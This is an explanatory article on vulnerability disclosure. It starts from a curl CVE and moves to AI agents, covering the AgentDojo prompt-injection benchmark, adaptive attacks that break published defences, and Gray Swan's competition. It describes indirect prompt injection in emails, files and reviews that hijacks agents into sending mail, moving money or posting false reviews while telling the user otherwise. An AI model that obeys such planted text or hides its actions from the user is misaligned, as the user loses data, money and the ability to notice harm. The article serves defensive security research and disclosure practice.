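# Disclosing and documenting security flaws in AI agents: how test authors and platform developers work together

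## How software vulnerabilities are disclosed, and what is different about agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can use to breach security. Disclosing it means reporting it to the people who can fix it and warning the people who use the product. The person who finds it often works outside the company that made the product. In the most common arrangement, coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately first and publishes it once it is fixed or an agreed time has passed.

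AI agents now need a disclosure practice too. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools and act for a user, for instance by reading mail or editing code. People who write security tests for agents keep finding ways to hijack them, and the developers of agent platforms have to learn of these findings, fix what they can and warn their users. Both groups can draw on customs developed for ordinary software, so this section begins with an ordinary software flaw.

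### A password leak in curl

curl is a widely used open-source program for transferring data over networks. On 24 June 2026 its maintainers published a vulnerability numbered CVE-2026-8926, which appears in the open vulnerability database OSV as OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026). A user could ask curl to look up credentials in a file called .netrc while giving a username, but no password, in the web address. If the file had no entry for that user, curl could pick up a different user's password for the same host.

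The report came in through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting channels. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, described what happens next in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), on his site daniel.haxx.se. Only the finder and curl's security team, seven people at the time, can see a new report. Someone on the team answers within the first hour on average. Three or four reports arrive each week, and the team dismisses most of them. The finder gets a quick verdict on the suspicion, and the maintainers have time to ask questions and run the finder's test code while, with luck, no attacker knows about the flaw.

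If the flaw is real, the finder and the team work out what triggers it and its possible consequences, agree on a severity from low to critical, and draft a first patch. They keep the vulnerability private during this work, a period called the embargo. curl releases a new version every eight weeks and usually holds the announcement until the next release, so the wait is at most 56 days.

For flaws of low or medium severity, the curl team proposes the patch in its public code repository without mentioning security, so that the patch gets more testing before release. Patches for more severe flaws are added only about 48 hours before release, but just two of about eighty vulnerabilities confirmed over roughly five years were rated above medium. Almost all of curl's security fixes are therefore public for a while without being identified as security fixes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks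 for vulnerabilities in widely used products, says in its policy FAQ that a public source patch is usually equivalent to disclosure, because attackers study patches (Google Project Zero, 2019). The curl team accepts this risk for minor flaws, and it rated this one low.

The curl team then writes an advisory, a public notice that names the vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. curl's advisories also list the code changes that introduced and fixed the flaw, and credit the finder. System administrators can use the advisory to find a safe version, in this case any after 8.20.0. About a week before release, the team sends the draft to a private mailing list for Linux distributions, the projects and companies that package curl for their own users. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* limits this head start to seven days because the list does not accept longer embargoes. On release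 day, the team publishes the fixed version, the advisory and the original report together.

Even when a fix exists, users may still wait for the companies that ship the product to adopt it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, named this delay the "upstream patch gap". Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, opened *Bug 2496760 (CVE-2026-8926)* (2026) for the curl flaw nine days after publication. It rated the flaw medium, and the entry still had the status "NEW" when it was last changed on 28 September. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* lists corrected packages for another curl flaw in the distribution's development versions, but the two releases in general use remain vulnerable, with the note "Minor issue".

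### From full disclosure to fixed deadlines

The orderly sequence at curl reflects a compromise that settled an old dispute between vendors and the people who find flaws. In the 1990s, many vendors treated reports as a nuisance or a legal threat and did not act on them. Some finders responded with full disclosure, publishing everything at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Each side had a valid objection to the other's approach. The finders argued that customers had a right to protect themselves and that only embarrassment made vendors act. The vendors replied that publication helped attackers before any customer had a patch.

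The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated between the people who find flaws and the vendors who fix them since 1988. It passes on reports when a finder cannot reach a vendor, and when a flaw affects several vendors, it tries to get them to agree on a publication date. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) is a handbook for the practice. Its web edition defines coordinated disclosure broadly as gathering information from finders, coordinating how it is shared among those concerned, and disclosing vulnerabilities and mitigations to them and to the public. An older name, "responsible disclosure", is still in common use. In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC objects that "responsible" is too vague, and that the responsible goal is to get users a fix, which notifying the vendor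 may not achieve.

Two international standards cover the vendor's part in handling vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating reports and producing remedies.

The people who find vulnerabilities introduced disclosure deadlines. For over a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. (Project Zero uses "coordinated disclosure" only for this vendor-timed arrangement, a narrower meaning than CERT/CC's.) Google Project Zero's current *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the technical details come out 30 days after the patch, so a fix on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. Otherwise, they come out on day 90. A vendor that has nearly finished a patch can get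 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days to release a patch instead of 90.

The 30 days give users time to install the update. In a 2020 trial, Project Zero published on day 90 regardless of when the flaw was fixed. Willis (2021) announced the change to the current rule. A patch released on day 85 would have left users five days under the old rule, and now leaves them 30. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details, so that companies downstream know a fix may be on its way. This newer policy was still on trial on 3 November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six reports past their deadline without a fix. Five of them were about Android or Pixel, which are Google's own products.

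By July 2025, Project Zero had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities under its 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, which it counts as 95.5% fixed in time. This rate is high, but it doesn't show how fast the same vendors would have fixed the flaws without a deadline. The team has made ten exceptions to the deadline. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected several chipmakers and operating systems at once.

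Google Project Zero also generally asks vendors not to share its reports with third parties under embargo, because it has seen leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include. If a vendor declines to fix a reported issue, the team treats it as an ordinary bug and publishes the details, reasoning that a vendor who sees no vulnerability has nothing to keep secret.

### Identifiers, weakness types and scores

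Red Hat's entry and curl's advisory both carry the number CVE-2026-8926, so a reader can be sure they concern the same flaw. The number comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. The bodies authorised to assign these numbers are called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Many are vendors, and curl is itself a CNA. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the CNA closest to the product gets the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number; otherwise, each should get its own. A vulnerability should get a number whether or not a fix exists.

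A CVE identifier refers to one specific flaw, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the kind of mistake behind it. The curl password leak, for example, falls under CWE-522, "Insufficiently Protected Credentials". Developers can use CWE to see when many seemingly unrelated bugs come from the same kind of mistake.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity by turning a handful of judgements into a number from 0 to 10. The vulnerability database GCVE reproduces the scoring of an earlier curl flaw, CVE-2025-14017. The attacker needs local access (weight 0.55), the attack is complex (0.44), it requires no prior privileges (0.85) and a user has to take part (0.62). In CVSS version 3.1, the exploitability part is 8.22 times the product of these weights, about 1.05. The effect on confidentiality and integrity is high (0.56 each) and there is none on availability,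 so the impact part is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)²), about 5.18. The sum, rounded up to one decimal, is 6.3, or "medium". Only the complexity weight can reflect that an attack succeeds unreliably, and it has just two values, 0.77 for low and 0.44 for high.

A disclosure policy is different from a bug bounty, though people often confuse them. A disclosure policy explains where to send a report, when to expect an answer, and how the parties settle the publication date. It may include a safe harbour, the vendor's promise not to take legal action against good-faith testing within its rules. A bug bounty pays for reports of flaws within a stated scope. At curl, as Stenberg described it in September 2025, the project ran the disclosure, and the finder could afterwards claim money from a separate outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty. The difference matters because a report can fall outside what a vendor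 pays for and still describe something that users ought to know.

### Does disclosure speed up patches?

The case for deadlines depends on the belief that publicity, or the threat of it, makes vendors release patches faster. The best-known test is by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service, and estimated that the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once a vulnerability was public. Open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones.

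However, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, reanalysed the researchers' data from 2001 to 2003 and found that, before any adjustment, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones. The blog's likely explanation is that finders tend to report dangerous flaws privately and vendors patch those faster. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that private reporting lengthens the wait for a patch by 35%, or 63% in a revised model, though it called the quality of its first model very poor. But the blog used a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient means that the patch comes sooner, and its averaged coefficient for private reporting is positive. Unless the variable is coded the opposite way from its description, the output points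 to faster patches after private reports, and the reanalysis should not count as support for Arora and colleagues.

Later work describes the pace of patching but doesn't isolate its cause or show what would have happened under another policy. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that in 77.56% of the cases it traced, the public learned of the vulnerability only after the vendor had released a fix. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports a median gap of 13.3 days between disclosure and patch for 365 vulnerabilities that were disclosed before they were patched.

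Publishing a working attack is different from disclosing that a flaw exists, and the evidence for it is weaker. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports an analysis of 473 exploited vulnerabilities by Kenna Security, a vendor, and the Cyentia Institute. In that analysis, attack code released before a patch gave criminals a head start and created no urgency among companies to fix the problem. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical vulnerabilities, found that remediation had not necessarily sped up even though the average time from reserving a CVE number to publication had fallen to about 33 days in 2024.

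A deadline probably helps with vendors who would otherwise delay, though the record doesn't prove it.

 All of this evidence also comes from products that a vendor could patch.

### How an email agent takes in hostile instructions

In a simple agent that handles email, the model takes in and produces text but cannot open a mailbox by itself. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. The tools are functions such as "search the inbox" and "send a message". The data are the messages, many of them written by strangers.

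A user asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail and answer anything urgent. The harness combines this request with the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, and passes them to the model as a single text. The model outputs a call to the inbox tool. The harness checks that the user permits such calls, fetches the messages with the user's credentials, adds them to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

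An attacker can get in when the harness adds the messages to the text the model reads. Suppose one email contains a passage that orders the agent to forward certain correspondence to an outside address. That passage is now in the same text as the user's request. If the model follows it, the model makes a well-formed call to the sending tool. The harness runs the call because the user allowed the agent to send mail, so the attack succeeds even though every component works as built.

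Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into text the model reads. It is indirect when the text comes from outside data, such as an email or a web page. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equally firm separation. Developers mark which parts of the text come from the user and which from a tool, but training only makes the model more likely to treat those parts differently and can't guarantee that it will.

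Four differences from the curl case follow, and they strain different parts of the process.

curl's maintainers could run the finder's test and see the wrong password appear, but the same hostile email may hijack an agent on one run and fail on the next. The finding is therefore an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. If the rate is 2% and attempts are independent, a developer who tries the attack ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing it succeed, and may close the report as unreproducible. An attacker who sends a hundred such emails has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

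Some agent flaws are ordinary bugs that a patch can fix, such as a harness that skips a permission check, but prompt injection may have no complete fix. A developer can retrain the model, filter incoming text, or require the user to approve each outgoing message, but each measure either lowers the risk without eliminating it or makes the agent less useful. Without a complete fix, developers have no safe version to list in an advisory, and an embargo that waits for one could last indefinitely. A fixed deadline would end the embargo, but Google Project Zero's reasons for publishing unfixed flaws apply poorly to agents. It argues that such cases are few, that a patch usually follows soon after, and that turning one of its reports into a working attack takes considerable skill. A prompt injection is ordinary text, and someone who has it may need to do little more than send it.

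Responsibility for an agent's security is divided. One company may train the model, another write the harness, a third supply the mail tool, and the user's employer set the permissions. Any of them could reduce the risk, but each can say that another should do it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a study of AI reporting systems, give the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which people use in several versions and modes, through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version and the access channel, but of these, most reporting systems collect only the model's name.

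One attack may work on many products. Ordinary software has this problem with shared libraries, but a vendor can check whether its product contains the library. An attack on an agent transfers if it succeeds against a model or setting other than the one it was made for, and the only way to find out is to try it. Longpre and colleagues note that companies that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so someone who finds a flaw common to many systems has to report it to each developer separately. Each additional recipient also becomes a party to the embargo, with its own timetable and another chance of a leak.

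## AgentDojo: a public test suite repaired and extended by its users

AgentDojo is an open-source test suite that measures how often prompt injection hijacks an agent. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released it in June 2024, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. Users have since found faults in the tests, sent back repairs, added tasks and built stronger attacks. The faults matter for disclosure because a faulty test can make a hijacked agent look safe.

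### How one test works

AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each setting has made-up data and a set of tools for the agent.

Each test pairs a user task with an injection task. The user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill saved in a file. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo plants the attack text where the agent will read it during the user task, in this example in the bill.

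When the agent finishes, a short program inspects the simulated bank account and counts the agent as hijacked if the payment to the attacker is there. Another program checks whether the agent paid the user's bill. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this method over asking a language model to judge the result, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task from the same setting gave 629 cases. Testers normally make one attempt per case, so the attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack succeeds. Most published results use the same attack text, a message that presents the attacker's goal as a task to complete before the user's request. Debenedetti and colleagues expected such fixed attacks to become outdated quickly, so they made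 it easy for others to add new ones.

### Repairs that returned to the original

One early user was the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute. In January 2025, its staff described several days of work on the suite in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. They fixed bugs in the existing cases and added attacker goals for three risks:

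- remote code execution, in which the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted address
- mass data theft, for instance sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger
- automated phishing, in which the agent emails a suspect link to everyone the user is due to meet

CAISI published its version as a fork, a separate copy of the code that can develop independently. A fork can diverge from the original until their results are no longer comparable, but this happened only in part here. According to the catalogue entry for the fork, U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), the original project has since adopted most of the bug fixes and the data-theft tasks. The entry does not mention the original adopting the command-line environment that CAISI built to test remote code execution. That environment is included in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version in a collection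 of tests that the UK AI Security Institute maintains.

The original suite has also grown. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 cases in version 1.2.1 of the tasks. All 320 additional cases are in the workspace setting, which still has 40 user tasks but now has 14 injection tasks instead of six.

AgentDojo's release notes, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, show that other repairs also came from outside the project. One user reported a series of faults in the checking programs, and the lead maintainer fixed them in a single release. Later notes credit task fixes to accounts called "alexandrasouly-aisi" and "EricWinsorDSIT", names that suggest the UK institute and its parent department. Another release corrected a check that could miss a hijack even when the model had carried out the attacker's goal. Any agent scored with the old check may have looked safer than it was, so published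 results need to include the version of the tasks used.

Users have continued to find faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) showed that the planted text can overwrite information the user task depends on. In the bill example, the attack replaces the payment details, so an agent that ignores the attack still can't pay the bill and looks less useful under attack than it is.

As of April 2026, the newest packaged release was 0.1.35, from 27 October 2025, and the package had about 3,900 downloads a week, according to *agentdojo* on the package index depscope. Researchers still use the suite widely. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran it on 13 models from six providers.

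### New attacks on an October 2024 model

CAISI also tested how well an agent resisted attacks written specifically for it. The agent ran on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. Newer models have since replaced it, so the rates are of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks using a random subset of the workspace user tasks and tested them on user tasks they had held back, which guards against attacks that work only on the requests they were tuned to. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had developed them only for the workspace.

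CAISI published the method, the success rates and its improvements to the code. The new attacks are not public, as Inspect Evals notes. Withholding them makes them harder for criminals to use, but other developers then can't check the 81% figure or test their own agents against the same attacks. CAISI did not say in its post whether it had given the attacks to Anthropic.

### Why 25 attempts gave 80%

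For five injection tasks, CAISI repeated each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when an attack counted as successful if any of the 25 attempts worked.

About a fifth of the attacks failed in all 25 attempts, so the probability of success must differ greatly from case to case. If every attempt had succeeded independently with probability 0.57, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, and almost every attack would have succeeded at least once.

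The two averages don't show how it differs. Both of the invented mixtures below match CAISI's figures:

| Mixture of cases | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases succeed about 71% of the time; 20% never do | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| 54% always succeed; 28% succeed one time in ten; 18% never do | 57% | 65% | 80% |

Counts for each case would show a developer which mixture is the real one. The difference matters because, in the second mixture, more than a quarter of the cases would usually pass a single test but still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

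They would also let readers calculate the risk for a different number of attempts. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), another agent security benchmark, uses a formula for the chance that k attempts all succeed, given c successes in n recorded attempts. An attacker needs only one success, and the chance of at least one in k attempts is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an attack succeeded in three of 25 attempts, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − C(22, 5)/C(25, 5), or about 50%.

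Averages such as the 57% figure can also hide differences in harm. CAISI's five injection tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to copying the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The ransom task succeeded less often but would do far more damage. Running a malicious script would also be severe, and it often succeeded.

Repeating an attack may also tell a tester less than the number of attempts suggests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model with a family of attacks that succeeded about half the time. Ten independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. The paper estimates a lower chance, 93.6% (interval 82.2% to 98.9%), when an attacker resends the same text ten times, because results for the same text tend to be similar. That estimate rests on only two samples per text. The test of 13 models ran them at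 temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output at each step, so repeated runs may be nearly identical.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a tester tries an attack 25 times and it never works. The usual 95% upper limit on the true success rate is the value p at which 25 failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11.

The true rate could therefore be as high as 11%. At that rate, an attacker who sends ten such emails has about a 70% chance of at least one success. A single failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%, and the tester would need 299 failures in a row to bring the limit below 1%.

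The same caution applies when a tester tries many cases once each. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that one older attack had no successes in 144 cases against a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent and, using a slightly more cautious formula, gives an upper limit of 2.6% on the success rate. That limit applies to the average across the cases, not to each case. If the attack worked nine times out of ten on one case and never on the others, the tester would still see 0 out of 144 one time in ten.

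These limits apply only to the attack the tester tried, and a different attack on the same agent could succeed almost every time.

### Defences that passed fixed tests and then failed

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how large that difference can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used adaptive attacks, in which a program or a person proposes an attack, sees how the defended system responds, revises the text and tries again. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

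Several of the tests used AgentDojo. One defence put special markers around parts of the text to help the model tell trusted from untrusted material, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted data. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

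Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. The researchers told the companies whose models they used about the competition's purpose and scope. They also published examples of successful attacks, arguing that keeping the results private would leave developers trusting defences that don't work.

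Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget, and when they attacked filters that detect injections, their search could use the filter's confidence score. Real attackers may rarely have these resources. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that had only a small number of tries and could see only whether each attack had worked. PIGuard, a filter that blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, still let 28% of this attacker's attempts through. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against the same filter, but in a different setup, so the extra resources may not explain the whole gap.

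Progent, a defence that restricts which tool calls an agent may make, kept attack success rates low even when Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks to it. This is better evidence than a fixed test could give, but a stronger attacker might still get through. Nasr and colleagues point out that the most a test can do is "*fail to prove that the defense is broken!*"

New tasks can expose weaknesses too. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, found that attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded more than four times as often on its tasks as on AgentDojo, where it measured a success rate of 1.9%.

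By 2026, AgentDojo's standard attack had become too weak to distinguish some agents. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran it on 20 banking cases with two current models and no added defence, and it never succeeded, so a defence could not have improved the result. But attackers can still hijack current models with other texts. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition in which attacks succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 frontier models tested. To address this, *SecPO* (2026) ran the standard attack on every case in the suite, then adapted attacks on 80 cases. It lists those cases by number so that another team can repeat the harder test on them.

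### Recording a failed attack

An attack may fail for reasons unrelated to security, such as the agent being unable to do what the attacker wants. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones often followed the injection but failed to complete the task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails at that too, its failure under attack is not evidence that it resisted.

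An attack may also partly succeed. One travel task requires the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, but it often did one of the two. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports a second, looser measure that also counts harmful tool calls with wrong or incomplete details. *Bounded Agents* found cases where the agent made the attacker's tool call but the checking program recorded the attack as a failure because some condition for the full goal was not met.

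Sometimes the model follows the attack but the harness stops it. *aiAuthZ* uses a gateway that checks tool calls before they run, and the gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker. The attack success rate was zero, but a developer who removed the gateway because of that score would expose users to those calls.

Small changes in the attack or the software can also change the result. In the original AgentDojo experiments, an attack that addressed the user by the wrong name succeeded 23.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% when it used no name. The public leaderboard gives a success rate of 47.7% for one version of GPT-4o, while Inspect Evals measured 31.4% for the same version. The two tests used different harnesses and probably different versions of the tasks, so the figures alone can't show which difference affected the result.

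A record of a failed attack should therefore let another tester repeat it and see how far it got. An entry might look like this invented example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact model version, temperature 1 |
| Harness and defences | Harness version 3.2; user approves outgoing payments |
| Test | AgentDojo tasks 1.2.1, banking, user task 0 with injection task 4 |
| Attack | Stored text with a reference number; written for this agent |
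| Attacker's effort | 40 revisions; attacker saw only success or failure |
| Result | 0 of 25 attempts; true rate could be up to 11% |
| Furthest point reached | Model requested the payment in 6 attempts; user approval stopped it |
| Ability check | Agent completed the same payment when the user asked for it |

A full transcript of each attempt preserves even more information. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes AgentDojo results case by case with transcripts. If the maintainers later correct a faulty check, someone with the transcripts can replay the recorded tool calls and score them again, even if the vendor has withdrawn the model. But transcripts also contain the attack text. A team that withholds its attacks, as CAISI did, can publish the counts but has to remove the attacks from the transcripts or share the transcripts privately with the developers who need them.

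## The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena: sharing attack data in tiers

In March 2026, the security company Gray Swan had to decide who could see the thousands of working attacks on AI agents produced in a public competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. It published a small number, gave AI laboratories part of the rest, and gave the full set to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Dziemian (2026) describes the competition and the release on Gray Swan's behalf in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*.

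### How the competition worked

Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The assistant reads the existing reviews first, and the participant writes the text of one of them. The attack succeeds if the assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user it posted a five-star one.

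An attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. According to Dziemian, earlier research had largely ignored concealment. Concealment matters because a user who sees an ordinary reply has no reason to cancel a payment or change a password.

Two judges scored the attempts. The tool judge, a program, checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, run the command or opened the page that the scenario specified. The prompt judge, a language model, scored the agent's last turn from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether the agent revealed that it had seen suspicious text. AgentDojo's designers had worried that an attack could also hijack a language model acting as judge. Gray Swan reduced that risk by removing the attacker's text from the conversation before the judge read it, although the agent's reply could still repeat some of that text.

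Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, though they did not know which model they were attacking.

### What the success rates measure

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Newer models have since replaced both. Excluding four pilot scenarios, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes continued at a roughly constant pace until the end, so a longer competition would probably have produced more.

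Because of the concealment rule, these rates are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and satisfied the prompt judge in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5 satisfied the prompt judge in only about 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its 0.5% implies a harmful action rate of about 2%. A developer who wants to know how often an agent does damage, whether or not the user notices, needs the rates of harmful action.

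The rates don't predict how often attackers would hijack agents in ordinary use. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them place around their models, and it disabled extended reasoning by default. Each attack had one chance to work, within a single agent turn, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that build up over several steps. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so their favourite techniques strongly influence the results.

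The 0.5% rate applies only to deliberate attacks, so the expected number of hijacks depends on how many attacks an agent encounters, which the competition did not measure. Dziemian argues that even this rate is serious because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but most emails and web pages are not attacks.

### Strong attacks work on weak models

After the competition, Gray Swan ran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Models that can't read images got only the text-based attacks. The results depended strongly on which model an attack had first succeeded against:

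| First succeeded against | Attacks in sample | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Above 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that succeeded against the most robust model usually worked on the others, but attacks that succeeded against weak models rarely worked on the most robust one. According to Gray Swan, an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, and other models share that weakness. Weaker models are also vulnerable to simple tricks that stronger ones have learned to resist. One family of 63 near-identical attacks, which presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with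 a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian concludes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can "likely crack everything". That goes a little too far, since attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 still failed on other models between 19% and 56% of the time. The direction of the effect is also much better supported than its size, because the sample has only 44 attacks, and they may not be independent, since a few participants wrote many similar ones. Even if they were independent, a measured rate of 44% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 58%.

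Attacks also transferred between models in an earlier Gray Swan competition, the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). They tried to elicit 44 kinds of harmful behaviour and could attack through the user's messages as well as through outside data. Zou, the competition's lead researcher, writes in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks worked across models.

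### Who received which attacks

Gray Swan divided the data from the 2026 Arena by recipient. The table includes open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so anyone can run them. Closed models are available only through a company's service.

| Recipient | What they received | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Scenarios, judging system and a small sample of attack data; 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B that had failed on every closed model | Lets anyone test a model or defence without exposing closed models |
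| Participating laboratories | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models | Training defences |
| UK AISI and CAISI | The full dataset | Running the complete test independently |

The laboratories did not receive all of the attacks. Gray Swan held some back so that it could use them in future tests.

The transfer results explain why Gray Swan released so little to the public. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 work about half the time or better on most other models. Attacks on Qwen are far less useful against strong models, and Gray Swan published only the Qwen attacks that had failed on every closed model. It described the widely transferable templates in general terms but withheld their text. Some test authors withhold details only for a fixed time, but Dziemian gives no date for releasing the rest.

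Giving a laboratory only the attacks on its own models protects its competitors, because an attack that works on a competitor's model could be used against that competitor's customers. Withholding attacks on open-weight models matters less, because anyone can already run these models privately and attack them without limit.

The two institutes don't sell models and have their own uses for the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* mentions using it to improve CAISI's security measurements and to advise on the design of later competitions.

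But the rule for laboratories could keep useful attacks from them if "their own models" means the models that participants originally attacked. Anthropic would then receive the attacks on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI would not, although at least 44% of them also work on OpenAI's models. The most widely effective attacks would go to the laboratory that least needs them to protect its model. Anthropic would miss some attacks too. About 67 attacks in the sample worked on Opus 4.5 when Gray Swan reran them, but at most 44 of those originally targeted Opus 4.5. Most of the others probably targeted Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, but some targeted GPT or Grok models.

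Gray Swan could send each laboratory every attack that worked on its models in the rerun, except for a random portion held back for testing. Every affected vendor would then be told, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure. Gray Swan may already do this, since "attack data on their own models" could cover the reruns.

### Smaller platforms and open-weight models

A small company that builds an agent on another company's model gets only what the public gets. It can run the scenarios with its own attacks and compare the published success rates when choosing a model, as CAISI recommends. It also benefits if the model's developer trains on the shared attacks. But it can't test its own harness and filters against the strongest shared attacks. Gray Swan, which decided who gets the data, also sells automated attack testing and runtime protection, so a platform with money could buy similar help from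 it.

Users of open-weight models have more reason to complain. Dziemian calls the 95 published attacks "safe to publish" because they do not compromise proprietary systems. But they did work on Qwen3 VL 235B, and people may be running agents on it. Its developer, Alibaba, can release a more robust version but can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

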